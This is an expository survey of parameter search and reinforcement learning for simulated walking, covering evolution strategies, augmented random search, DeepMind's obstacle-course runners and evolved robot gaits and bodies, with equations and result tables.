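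Farghdani and Chhabra's method avoids two weeks of preparation but needs a correct diagnosis and an accurate model of the damaged robot. It also treats any faulty leg as useless, whereas a map-based search can find a gait that still uses a weak or shortened leg.

Another approach is to use reinforcement learning to train a policy in simulation on many bodies with different faults, so that it learns to change its commands in response to recent sensor readings. It can begin to adjust while the robot is walking, without stopping to test separate gaits. It is weaker against damage unlike anything in its training, whereas Cully and colleagues' robot needed no examples of damage, only a stored gait that still worked. A direct comparison would have to use the same robot and include faults that the policy had never encountered.

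## Evolution strategies and random search on the MuJoCo benchmarks

In 2017 and 2018, four groups tested how much of deep reinforcement learning they needed to make a simulated body walk. They kept the bodies and the simulator fixed and changed the search method or the controller. Groups at OpenAI and Uber searched for the weights of neural networks using only the total reward of each trial. Groups at the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley, replaced the neural network with a single matrix of weights.

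All four used the MuJoCo benchmarks in OpenAI Gym, a library of standard tasks. Swimmer is a short chain of links. Hopper has one leg, and Ant has four. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two legs and move in a vertical plane. Humanoid, the hardest body to control, has 376 sensor readings and 17 joint torques. Its reward at each time step is its forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus penalties for effort and hard impacts. A trial lasts up to 1,000 steps, and researchers commonly treat a total reward of 6,000 as solving the task.

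### The evolution strategies update

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI keep one controller, a vector $\theta$ of network weights, and in each generation move it towards the random perturbations that scored best. CMA-ES, which tuned the animators' walkers, also learns which parameters should vary together. The OpenAI method doesn't learn this and perturbs every weight by the same typical amount, $\sigma$.

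Let $F(\theta)$ be the total reward of a trial. Because a walker's score can change abruptly, the method improves a blurred version of $F$, the average score over random perturbations:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)$$

Each entry of $\epsilon$ is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose there is one weight, and the score is 0 below $\theta = 1$ and 10 above it. At $\theta = 0.9$ the slope of $F$ is zero, so it doesn't show which way to change the weight. But with $\sigma = 0.1$, 16% of perturbed copies land above 1, which makes the blurred score $J$ 1.6. At $\theta = 0.95$ it is 3.1, so $J$ slopes up towards the higher score.

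To find this slope in general, write $z = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$ for a perturbed controller and $p_\theta(z)$ for its probability density. Then $J(\theta) = \int F(z)\,p_\theta(z)\,dz$, and $\theta$ appears only in the density. For a bell curve centred on $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z) = p_\theta(z)\,\frac{z-\theta}{\sigma^2} = p_\theta(z)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

Substituting this into the integral gives

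$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\bigl[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\bigr]$$

The program estimates the expectation from $n$ trials with scores $F_i$ and takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The update uses only the scores and needs no derivative of $F$.

Salimans and colleagues tested perturbations in mirrored pairs, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. Take a controller with two weights, $\theta = (0.5, -0.2)$, with $\sigma = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and one pair:

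| Perturbation | Weights in the trial | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | (0.6, −0.4) | 3 |
| (−1, 2) | (0.4, 0.0) | 2 |

The weighted sum is $3 \times (1,-2) + 2 \times (-1,2) = (1,-2)$. The factor $\alpha/(n\sigma)$ is $0.01/(2 \times 0.1) = 0.05$, so $\theta$ moves by $(0.05, -0.10)$ to $(0.55, -0.30)$. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the step, because the extra terms cancel. Without the mirrored trial, adding 100 would produce a much larger step in a random direction.

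The program also replaces the scores with their ranks before each update. This limits the influence of a single lucky trial and makes the search less likely to settle early on a poor solution.

Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with policy-gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning that usually adds noise to the actions at every step. In a long trial, this makes it necessary to separate the effects of many random changes on the reward. According to their analysis, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, whereas that of evolution strategies does not depend on it. Estimates of future reward can reduce the policy-gradient variance, but they may introduce bias.

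### Shared seeds and 1,440 processors

A random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Salimans and colleagues gave every processor the seeds of all the others, so after a trial a processor sent out only its score. The others could recreate its perturbation from the seed and calculate the same update.

A Humanoid network with two layers of 64 neurons has about 29,000 parameters. Processors that share gradients would exchange a number for each parameter, but with evolution strategies each processor sends only one number per trial. Every processor stores a large block of random numbers and picks perturbations from it, so the perturbations are not strictly independent, but Salimans and colleagues did not find this to be a problem.

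Over seven repetitions, evolution strategies took a median of about 11 hours to reach a score of 6,000 on Humanoid using one 18-core machine, and 10 minutes using 1,440 cores. Salimans and colleagues put the usual training time for reinforcement learning at about a day.

The table compares how many simulation steps evolution strategies and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) needed to reach the same performance. TRPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each entry gives the steps evolution strategies needed as a multiple of TRPO's, for a given share of the progress TRPO made in 5 million steps. The results are averages over six runs.

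| Body | To reach 25% of TRPO's progress | To reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 7.88 |

Evolution strategies needed less data to make early progress on all four bodies, but about seven to eight times as much to refine a gait on Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper and Swimmer, the program restricted each action to ten levels, because small changes to the weights otherwise produced too little variety in behavior.

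On Humanoid, evolution strategies also produced a wider variety of gaits, with some policies walking forward and others sideways or backward. Salimans and colleagues never saw the sideways or backward walks with TRPO, and they attribute the variety to perturbing the policy's weights instead of its actions. The reward depends on speed in one fixed direction, so a body can earn it whichever way it faces. This is fairly direct evidence that the search method can affect a gait even if the body, world and reward stay the same, though they do not report how often each gait appeared.

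### A genetic algorithm for deep networks

Evolution strategies follow an estimated gradient, so their success did not show that mutation and selection alone could train a large network. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they could, using a deliberately simple genetic algorithm. The algorithm uses truncation selection, in which only the highest-scoring members of the population can reproduce and each is equally likely to become a parent.

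For Humanoid, each generation had 12,500 new networks and one unaltered copy of the best network so far. The program averaged each network's score over five trials, and the top 625 became the parents of the next generation. The program did not use crossover, so each child was a copy of one parent with a small random number added to each weight.

A Humanoid network had about 167,000 parameters, compared with 800 in the controller of the HyperNEAT quadruped. To avoid storing and sending them all, Such and colleagues recorded each network as the seed of its initial weights and the seeds of its mutations:

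$$\theta^n = \theta^{n-1} + \sigma\,\varepsilon(\tau_n)$$

The seed $\tau_n$ determines the vector of changes $\varepsilon(\tau_n)$, so a network can be stored as a list of seeds. Each seed takes 28 bits, so the list for a network that is 1,500 generations old takes about 5.3 kilobytes, while its weights would take about 670 kilobytes at four bytes each. The list grows with the number of generations but not with the size of the network. Only networks that evolved in this way can be stored like this, since an arbitrary set of weights has no list of seeds that produced it.

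The genetic algorithm trained Humanoids that walked well, but its median score took about 1,500 generations to pass 6,000, compared with about 100 for evolution strategies. The difference in trials was probably larger. The genetic algorithm ran 62,500 trials per generation, or about 94 million over 1,500 generations. Such and colleagues say evolution strategies used 10,000 perturbed copies per generation, which would make about a million trials over 100 generations if each copy ran once.

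They do not know why the algorithm was so slow on Humanoid. On 13 Atari video games, it did about as well overall as evolution strategies and two reinforcement learning methods.

Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms also differed on a maze task. Evolution strategies got stuck near a narrow corridor in eight of ten runs, which had not happened with genetic algorithms. Such and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies follow the average score. If one perturbed robot gets through the corridor but most crash into its walls, the average falls, and $\theta$ moves away. A genetic algorithm can keep the one that gets through. The researchers did not test whether this difference helps explain the Humanoid result.

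### Walking with a single matrix

Both of these methods still trained neural networks. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, kept a policy-gradient method and simplified the controller instead. In their linear policy, each joint torque is a weighted sum of the current sensor readings plus a constant:

$$a = Ws + b$$

For Humanoid, $W$ has 17 rows and 376 columns, or 6,392 weights. During training the program adds random noise to the torques so that the policy tries different actions.

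Such a controller has no memory or oscillator, so the rhythm of its gait has to come from feedback through the body, as in Miconi and Channon's crawler.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tried a slightly richer policy, which passes the sensor readings through many sine functions with fixed random weights. They trained only the final layer. The table compares each policy's average scores over three runs with published scores for neural networks trained with TRPO.

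| Body | Linear | Random sine features | Neural network with TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy came close to or beat the neural network on every body, and the sine features beat it on five of the six. High scores on these tasks therefore did not require a deep network.

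Controllers could score highly without being able to recover from disturbances. The standard tasks start the body close to one posture and often end the trial when it falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push could knock over a trained walker, which then could not get up. They also found that a swimmer could not turn back after being rotated to face another way.

They then changed the tasks. Some trials started with the walker lying on the ground, a fall no longer ended the trial, and the reward for Hopper and Walker2d became

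$$r = v_x - 3\,(p_z - p_z^{\text{des}})^2 - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $v_x$ is forward speed, $p_z$ is the height of the torso and $p_z^{\text{des}}$ is the desired height. The height term gives a fallen body a reason to get up. In other changes they made the bodies heavier or weaker, which made the movements look more realistic.

Hopper learned to get up and then hop. Policies trained from varied starting positions also resisted pushes best, although they had not been pushed during training. On the modified Walker2d, a policy with 500 sine features scored highest, followed by the neural network. The linear policy could get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded that the standard benchmarks were too limited to settle which kind of controller is best.

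### Augmented random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, combined the two simplifications. They kept the linear policy and searched for its weights with mirrored perturbations. The basic search is at least 50 years old, and they made three additions to it:

- **Scaling by the spread of rewards.** The program divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards it uses. Once a Humanoid walks well, a small change to its weights can make it fall early, so rewards vary much more than at the start. Without this scaling, updates after 300 rounds would be about a thousand times larger than at first.
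- **Normalizing the sensors.** The program subtracts each sensor's average from its reading and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose one sensor reads between 90 and 100 and another between −1 and 1. A change of 0.01 in a weight alters the torque by 0.9 to 1.0 through the first sensor but by at most 0.01 through the second. After normalization, both weights have a similar influence.
- **Using only the best directions.** For each pair of perturbations, the program looks at the higher of the two rewards. It ranks the pairs by this number and uses only the top $b$ of them. If both rewards are low, the pair gives little reason to move either way.

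With all three additions, the update for the matrix of weights $M$ is

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\bigl[r_k^{+} - r_k^{-}\bigr]\,\delta_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is a random direction, $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$ are the rewards of its two trials, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the $2b$ rewards.

In an invented round, the program tests three directions and keeps two:

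| Direction | Reward in the + trial | Reward in the − trial | Higher reward | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_1$ | 900 | 400 | 900 | Yes |
| $\delta_2$ | 300 | 250 | 300 | No |
| $\delta_3$ | 850 | 950 | 950 | Yes |

The four rewards it uses have a standard deviation of about 219, so the update is $\alpha\,(1.14\,\delta_1 - 0.23\,\delta_3)$. The controller moves mainly along $\delta_1$ and slightly against $\delta_3$.

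Mania and colleagues call the method augmented random search (ARS). Unlike Salimans and colleagues' program, it uses the rewards themselves instead of their ranks and has no neural network. The version without normalization reached the target scores on five bodies but could not train Humanoid.

### The reward for standing still

In the Humanoid task, the simulated body earns 5 points for each step it stays upright. If it stands still for all 1,000 steps, it earns 5,000 points minus a small penalty for effort. Falling forward at the end of the trial raises the total above 5,000. Sims's first land creatures also gained fitness by falling, but on a larger scale.

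This survival bonus can also keep a search from finding a walking gait. The example below ignores penalties and gives a moving body 2 points per timestep for its speed.

| Behaviour | Total with the bonus | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 0 |
| Lunges forward and falls after 100 steps | 700 | 200 |
| Walks unsteadily and falls after 400 steps | 2,800 | 800 |
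| Walks for 1,000 steps | 7,000 | 2,000 |

With the bonus, standing still scores higher than either form of movement that ends in a fall, even though such movement may be a step towards walking. ARS often found controllers that stood still for the whole trial. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus from the reward on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid during training, and restored it when they reported scores.

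They suspect that the designers included the bonus to help policies with random actions. The bonus can leave other policies stuck standing still, but this is less likely when actions are random because the policy keeps moving.

The bonus also makes some target scores hard to interpret. Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280 as the target for Humanoid, only 280 points more than it earns by standing still. They watched the policies and judged them competent at that level, but Mania and colleagues considered the score a poor measure of locomotion and used 6,000 instead.

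### Comparisons and a hundred random seeds

The first comparison is based on the average number of trials needed to reach a target score. The ARS figures come from three random seeds and use the best version of the method for each body.

| Body | Target score | ARS | Policy gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 1,450 | Not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
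| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | About 130,000 | Not reported |

ARS needed the fewest trials on four bodies, was slightly behind the linear policy gradient on Humanoid, and lost to TRPO on Walker2d.

Two newer reinforcement learning methods were stronger competitors. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a successor to TRPO that is easier to use. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses data from earlier trials and encourages varied actions. Mania and colleagues estimated both methods' scores from graphs in other papers, so the scores are approximate.

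| Body | Simulated steps | ARS | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | PPO: 110 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | PPO: 2,300 |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | SAC: 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | PPO: 1,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | SAC: 11,500 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | PPO: 3,500 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | SAC: 3,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | SAC: 2,500 |

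PPO won clearly on Walker2d, and SAC won on HalfCheetah and Ant. The best HalfCheetah score from any ARS run was 6,722, far below SAC's.

On Humanoid, the best ARS policy scored 11,600, which Mania and colleagues describe as the highest reward in the literature at the time. This was the best result across three seeds and all the settings they tried, so a typical run would score lower. The linear policy of Rajeswaran and colleagues had scored 6,440 on the same benchmark. If both bodies stayed up for the whole trial, 5,000 points of each score came from the bonus, and the part from moving rose from 1,440 to 6,600. A linear controller could do much better than the earlier training method had shown. Removing the bonus during training may be one reason for the improvement, but Mania and colleagues did not test this separately.

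They then repeated the training with 100 new random seeds per body. ARS succeeded in about 70% of runs on every body except Walker2d, where it succeeded in only 20%. Some unsuccessful runs would have reached high scores with more training, while others settled on a movement that no small change could improve.

If a method succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that three random seeds all succeed is 0.8%. ARS nevertheless had a competitive three-seed average on Walker2d. Mania and colleagues had chosen its settings on those same three seeds, so they may have suited those seeds unusually well. Mania and colleagues warn that such tuning makes a method look more efficient than it is, especially since published comparisons leave out the tuning trials.

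The 100 runs on Humanoid also produced many different gaits. In some, the humanoid walked backwards, hopped on one leg or moved in a swirling motion, mostly on seeds where training was slow. The controllers had no layers or internal state and all trained with the same reward, yet changing the random seed was enough to change the gait.

### Processor time

Running 100 seeds was practical because each run took little compute. The table shows the number of processors multiplied by the time taken to reach a reward of 6,000 on Humanoid. The ARS times are medians over 100 seeds.

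| Method | Processors | Minutes | Processor-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | 18 | 657 | 11,826 |
| Evolution strategies | 1,440 | 10 | 14,400 |
| Evolution strategies, later version | 8,192 | 3.7 | About 30,300 |
| ARS | 48 | 21 | 1,008 |
| ARS, faster machine | 18 | 41 | 738 |
| ARS, slower machine | 18 | 57 | 1,026 |

ARS used about one-twelfth to one-twentieth of the processor time of the original evolution strategies runs, depending on which machines are compared. Mania and colleagues claim at least a 15-fold saving in their abstract, which holds for only some of these comparisons. The earlier experiments may also have used slower processors. Part of the saving comes from the controller, since a matrix takes less computation than a neural network.

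Run times varied widely around the median. On 48 processors, the fastest tenth of runs finished within 10 minutes, while a quarter took more than 45.

### Strong search or easy tasks

These results can be read as evidence that searching directly over a controller's parameters works better than its reputation suggests. On several bodies, it did not need far more data than methods that explore through individual actions, contrary to what many researchers had expected.

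Evolution strategies and ARS are both parameter searches, but they needed very different amounts of data. To match the score TRPO reached on Hopper in 4.6 million steps, evolution strategies needed 31.6 million and ARS needed 2 million. On Walker2d, TRPO needed 4.8 million steps, evolution strategies 37.9 million and ARS 8.1 million. ARS also differs from evolution strategies in its linear controller, normalized sensors and lack of a survival bonus, so the type of search cannot by itself explain why ARS needed less data. The genetic algorithm, another parameter search, was much slower still on Humanoid.

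The other interpretation is that the tasks are easier than they look. Two unrelated training methods both succeeded with a linear policy, which supports this view for movement on flat ground from a fixed starting posture. The pushes and varied starts showed how much the standard tasks leave out. Such and colleagues had found something similar in video games, where trying random networks and keeping the best one beat evolution strategies on three of 13 games.

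Unreliable baselines add to the doubt. On HalfCheetah, one published TRPO policy scored 3,430 after 4,250 trials, or about 4.25 million steps if each trial ran its full length. Salimans and colleagues' tuned version scored 2,386 after 5 million steps. In another group's comparison, TRPO scored about 1,800 after 10 million steps. A new method could therefore beat TRPO or lose to it depending on which of these results its developers used for comparison.

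Mania and colleagues also tested ARS on a control problem with a known optimal solution. The controller had to steady a small system while using little effort. Without control, the system's deviations grow by about 2.4% per step, or roughly tenfold in 100 steps. ARS found nearly optimal controllers, but a method that estimated the system's equations from data and then calculated a controller needed orders of magnitude fewer samples. At least for this simple system, a method could match reinforcement learning's sample efficiency and still use far more data than necessary.

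Overall, the evidence favours the second reading for the standard walking tasks. Parameter search solved them, often with little computation, but SAC's large lead on HalfCheetah shows that other methods were still useful even on these tasks. The results provide little evidence about tasks that require a body to see obstacles, change direction or recover from a fall.

### After 2018

Evolution strategies were fast because they ran many trials at once with little communication. Graphics processors (GPUs) soon gave reinforcement learning a similar advantage. In *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues simulated hundreds to thousands of bodies on one GPU. They used PPO to train a humanoid to run, which took less than 20 minutes on one GPU and one CPU core.

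That is about the median time of ARS on 48 cores, but the tasks differed. Liang and colleagues used a more complex body with controllable ankles, a smaller survival bonus, and extra reward terms to make the gait look natural. Their target of 5,000 corresponded to a speed of about 4 m/s. Faster simulation on GPUs reduces the lead of evolution strategies, but an evolutionary search can also run its trials on a GPU.

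By 2022, Nikita Rudin and colleagues were using parallel simulation to train legged robots in minutes with deep reinforcement learning. Generic neural networks trained this way are now common for four-legged robots. Researchers still use parameter search for controllers that do not fit standard training methods. Bhattasali and colleagues chose evolution strategies for their 2024 spinal-cord model because they were the easiest method to use with it. In preliminary tests with ordinary networks, evolution strategies and standard reinforcement learning performed similarly on the study's tasks.

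In 2025, *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* used the OpenAI method to train a transformer, a much larger type of network than those used in 2017, to walk well on Humanoid. Researchers also still evolve small networks for voxel robots and use CMA-ES to tune rhythm-and-reflex controllers. Outside locomotion, Xin Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies in 2025 to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters.

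## DeepMind's 2017 obstacle-course runners compared with the evolved creatures

The standard MuJoCo tasks mostly test movement over flat ground. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (July 2017), Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses. They wanted to find out whether a varied world could produce complex movement from a simple reward. Researchers in evolutionary robotics had been studying related questions since the 1990s.

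### Bodies, courses and rewards

Heess and colleagues used three fixed bodies in MuJoCo: a two-legged walker, restricted to a vertical plane, with six driven joints; a quadruped with eight; and a humanoid with 21. The program generated a new course for every trial from hurdles, gaps, walls to walk round, platforms to jump onto or crouch under, and uneven ground with ramps and hills. Some courses had one kind of obstacle, and others had several.

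The humanoid's reward at each time step was

$$r = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2 + 0.02$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its forward and sideways speeds, $y$ is its distance from the centre of the track and $u$ is the vector of joint torques. The cap $v_{\max}$ was usually 4 m/s. The last term is a bonus for not falling. Before the penalty for effort, a humanoid on the centre line earns 0.02 per step if it stands still and about 1.0 if it walks at 1 m/s. Standing still was therefore much less attractive than in OpenAI Gym's Humanoid task, where it earned 5 points per step. A trial ended early if the humanoid's head sank too low, much like the height rule for Reil and Husbands' biped.

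The planar walker earned 10 points per step for each metre per second of forward speed and lost points if its torso was not 1.2 m above its feet. Crouching to 0.6 m lost it 0.6 points, as much as slowing down by 6 cm per second. A walker that crouched to pass under a platform therefore earned more than one that stood upright and got stuck. Heess and colleagues adapted this scoring from earlier reward functions and did not change it to encourage particular movements.

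The policies also received the height of the ground around the body. The planar walker had 50 measurements, from 2 m behind it to 8 m ahead. The other two bodies had a two-dimensional grid that reached 5.6 m ahead and 4 m to each side, so a humanoid running at 4 m/s could detect an obstacle 1.4 seconds before reaching it. These heights came directly from the simulator, without camera errors. One part of the neural network processed them, and another processed the signals from the body. The policies learned much faster with this division than with a single fully connected network.

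### Results on varied and graded courses

The planar walker reliably learned, across random seeds, to crouch under platforms and jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself. The quadruped learned to climb or jump over some obstacles and walk around others. The humanoid learned to jump gaps and run between walls, but its gaits varied widely from seed to seed. Heess and colleagues obtained several good policies for each terrain, along with many awkward gaits that resulted from loopholes in the task specification or from training getting stuck at a poor solution.

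The DeepMind researchers also compared two kinds of hurdle course for the planar walker. One mixed low and high hurdles at random, and the other started with low hurdles and gradually raised them along the track. The policy trained on the graded course improved faster on both easy and hard test courses. On a graded course, the walker reaches high hurdles only after clearing low ones, so its early trials mostly involve hurdles it has some chance of clearing.

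In another test, Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles. They then changed the friction, joint strength and slope, or added rubble. Policies trained on hurdles tended to perform better under these changes, in some cases clearly better. Both comparisons use representative policies, so they show little about how much the effect varies between training runs.

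### Minimal simulations and the reality gap

A controller can also fail outside the simulator. If every trial uses the same friction, for example, evolution may produce steps that work only with that friction. Nick Jakobi's "minimal simulations" address this by modelling only the interactions that a behaviour needs. His *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) recommends randomly varying everything else between trials, so that controllers depending on it cannot score well consistently. The modelled interactions should also vary somewhat, to allow for errors in the model. Deep-learning researchers later used a similar approach called domain randomization.

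Jakobi's eight-legged robot was about 30 cm long and had 16 motors. His simulation did not calculate contact forces. It added up the movements of the legs on each side of the body, giving more weight to legs closer to the ground. Suppose each of four legs moves 0.1 units, with two pushing back at a weight of 0.8 and two returning at a weight of 0.2. That side of the robot advances by

$$2(0.1 \times 0.8) - 2(0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.12$$

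If all four legs had the same weight, their movements would cancel out. On the physical robot, a raised leg does not push at all, so this model is wrong for most movements. But it is roughly right for the best controllers, which push with legs firmly on the ground and return them high in the air. The model also gives a controller partial credit for lifting a returning leg slightly, which helps with the bootstrap problem.

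The controller had eight copies of a six-neuron circuit, based on the network in Beer and Gallagher's insect. Its genotype held 177 numbers. Nearly every run produced reliable controllers within about 3,500 generations. This took 14 hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 11 weeks on the physical robot.

Jakobi reports that these controllers also worked on the physical robot. He gives no measurements of its movement because the robot had no sensors to record the positions of its legs. The simulation needed no random variation because its model of successful walking was close enough. This robot therefore supports modelling only what successful behaviour requires, but it does not test randomization. Filliat, Kodjabachian and Meyer used the same strategy in *Evolution of neural controllers for locomotion and obstacle avoidance* to evolve controllers that worked on a physical six-legged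 robot.

The DeepMind runners existed only in simulation, so they provide no direct evidence on the reality gap.

### AIBO gaits on an obstructed carpet

Evolving gaits on the robot itself requires no simulator. Gregory Hornby worked on this at Sony in 1998 and 1999. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, Takamura and colleagues, 2005) describes how the robots ran the evolutionary program on their own processors and scored themselves. A robot measured its distance from a coloured strip, moved for up to seven seconds, and measured again. The score for each trial was its speed multiplied by a measure of straightness, or zero if it fell. Each gait's fitness was the average of three trials.

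The team first used a prototype whose gait had 20 adjustable parameters. After 330 evaluations, it could pace (move the legs on each side together) at 10.2 metres per minute, compared with 6 metres per minute for its best hand-designed gait. But the evolved gaits often worked quite differently on another surface or on another robot of the same model.

Hornby and colleagues laid six plastic rods across the carpet to make the task harder for the first AIBO sold to consumers. They ran three evolutionary searches with the rods and three without. Each search tested 500 gaits and took about 25 hours. Robots that took low steps caught their feet on the rods and fell, so gaits with higher steps replaced those with low steps.

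They then tested the best gait from each carpet on four surfaces with three robots. The gait that evolved with the rods was faster on all four. A further search, starting from one of the better gaits, produced a trot that moved at 9 metres per minute on the rough surface. Sony used this trot in the consumer robot.

The test closely resembles DeepMind's comparison of hurdles with flat ground, and its results are consistent with DeepMind's, but it is small, with only one gait from each carpet. The AIBO gaits repeated a fixed cycle without sensor feedback, so the robot had to take high steps all the time, whereas DeepMind's planar walker could limit its jumps to the hurdles.

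### Bodies that changed during evolution

An experimenter can make a task easier at first by changing the body instead of the terrain. In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, Bongard (2011) evolved neural networks for simulated four- and six-legged robots that had to reach a light 20 m away. In the main condition, a robot started each trial as a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as it moved. Once a controller reached the light, the program made the legs grow sooner. In the fourth and last stage, the robot had full-length legs from the start.

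Bongard compared this with four other conditions, using two bodies and five positions of the light. He ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 5,000 runs. The networks had 270 parameters for the four-legged body and 624 for the six-legged one.

In the main condition, the six-legged robot reached its goal with fewer evaluations than one that always had full legs, for all five positions of the light. For the four-legged robot, the difference was significant only in the hardest task, with the light 45 degrees to one side. The resulting controllers also coped better with small random disturbances. Bongard suggests they were more robust because their ancestors had to work with a wider range of relationships between motor commands and sensor readings.

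Changing the body only between stages, rather than during trials, made the search slower than using full legs throughout. Each new stage gave the controllers a body they had never moved, and their scores dropped sharply. When the legs grew during a trial, the controllers had already experienced every intermediate shape. DeepMind's graded course similarly put easy and hard obstacles in the same trial. In both experiments, the researchers designed the progression.

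Bongard later studied development in soft robots with Kriegman and Cheney. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard, 2018) reports that the robots evolved bodies that tolerated changes in their control.

### Icy ground and complex bodies

The ground can also affect which bodies evolve. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* (2014), Auerbach and Bongard compared flat ground with 49 terrains covered by rows of slippery blocks. The blocks' height and spacing each took seven values, from 2.5 cm to 1.6 m. A creature could not grip the tops of the blocks, so it had to reach into the gaps to push itself along.

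A CPPN determined the shape of each body, while the controllers were deliberately simple. There were 100 runs on each icy ground and 100 matching runs on flat ground, for a total of 9,800. The whole study, including further experiments with a different selection rule, took more than 100 years of processor time.

To measure the complexity of a body, Auerbach and Bongard used the entropy of its surface curvature, a measure of how varied the curvature is:

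$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the curvature values that fall in range $i$. With base-2 logarithms, $H$ is 0 for a surface with the same curvature everywhere and 3 for one whose curvature is spread equally over eight ranges. The best creatures from all the runs had $H$ values from 0.66 to 3.84.

Selection for distance made bodies more complex than chance would explain. Auerbach and Bongard then added selection for simple bodies, so complexity remained only if it helped a creature move. With both pressures, complex environments tended to produce more complex bodies than flat ground did.

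*Criticality-Driven Evolution of Adaptable Morphologies of Voxel-Based Soft-Robots* (2021) quotes an objection that such a measure reveals little about recognizable traits, such as the number of limbs. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, used a wider set of measures for bodies, controllers and behaviour. They found that changes in the environment altered these traits to different degrees.

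### A point-by-point comparison

The table compares the DeepMind runners with evolutionary work from before July 2017.

| Feature | Earlier evolutionary work | DeepMind's runners | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | Distance or speed, from the early 1990s | Speed, with smaller terms for posture, effort or position | Anticipated |
| Unplanned gaits | Crawling, hopping, swimming and others | Jumping, crouching and turning | Anticipated |
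| Varied worlds | Rods on AIBO's carpet; random variation between trials | A new course in every trial | Partly anticipated |
| Graded difficulty | Staged tasks; bodies that gradually grew legs | Hurdles that rose along the course | Anticipated |
| Exploits | Falls and simulator faults | Humanoid gaits that used gaps in the task specification | Anticipated |
| Body | Fixed or evolved | Fixed | Anticipated |
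| Size of controller | Often under 1,000 parameters; about 29,000 in OpenAI's Humanoid network | 80,000 weights between hidden layers in the flat-ground humanoid network | Partly anticipated |
| Terrain perception | Usually none, or a few touch and distance sensors | Ground heights several metres ahead | New to the evolved walkers |
| Learning signal | Usually one score per trial | A reward at every step | New to the evolved walkers |
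| Computation | Parallel trials; over 100 processor-years in the icy-ground study | Parallel trials; no total reported | Partly anticipated |

The 2017 study's general claim that a varied world can produce robust movement from a simple score was not new, and an evolutionary roboticist could reasonably argue that the study mainly repeated known principles on a larger scale. Hornby and colleagues had already found that an obstructed surface produced a more robust gait, and staged tasks were common by the 1990s. Optimization under wind and other disturbances had also changed how animated figures walked.

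The DeepMind runners had to adjust their steps to the terrain ahead, so scale alone does not account for what they could do. Suppose a humanoid takes 1.2 m strides towards a gap that begins 4.5 m ahead. Its fourth step would land at 4.8 m, inside the gap. If it shortened its strides to 1.1 m, the fourth step would land at 4.4 m, just before the edge. A robot that repeats a fixed gait cannot make this adjustment, and a DeepMind runner could not rely on a memorized sequence of steps because every course was different.

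Like the DeepMind runners, Jakobi's robot responded to its surroundings, but it avoided obstacles instead of crossing them. His fitness function specified how the robot should respond to each sensor, whereas DeepMind's reward did not specify when to jump, crouch or turn.

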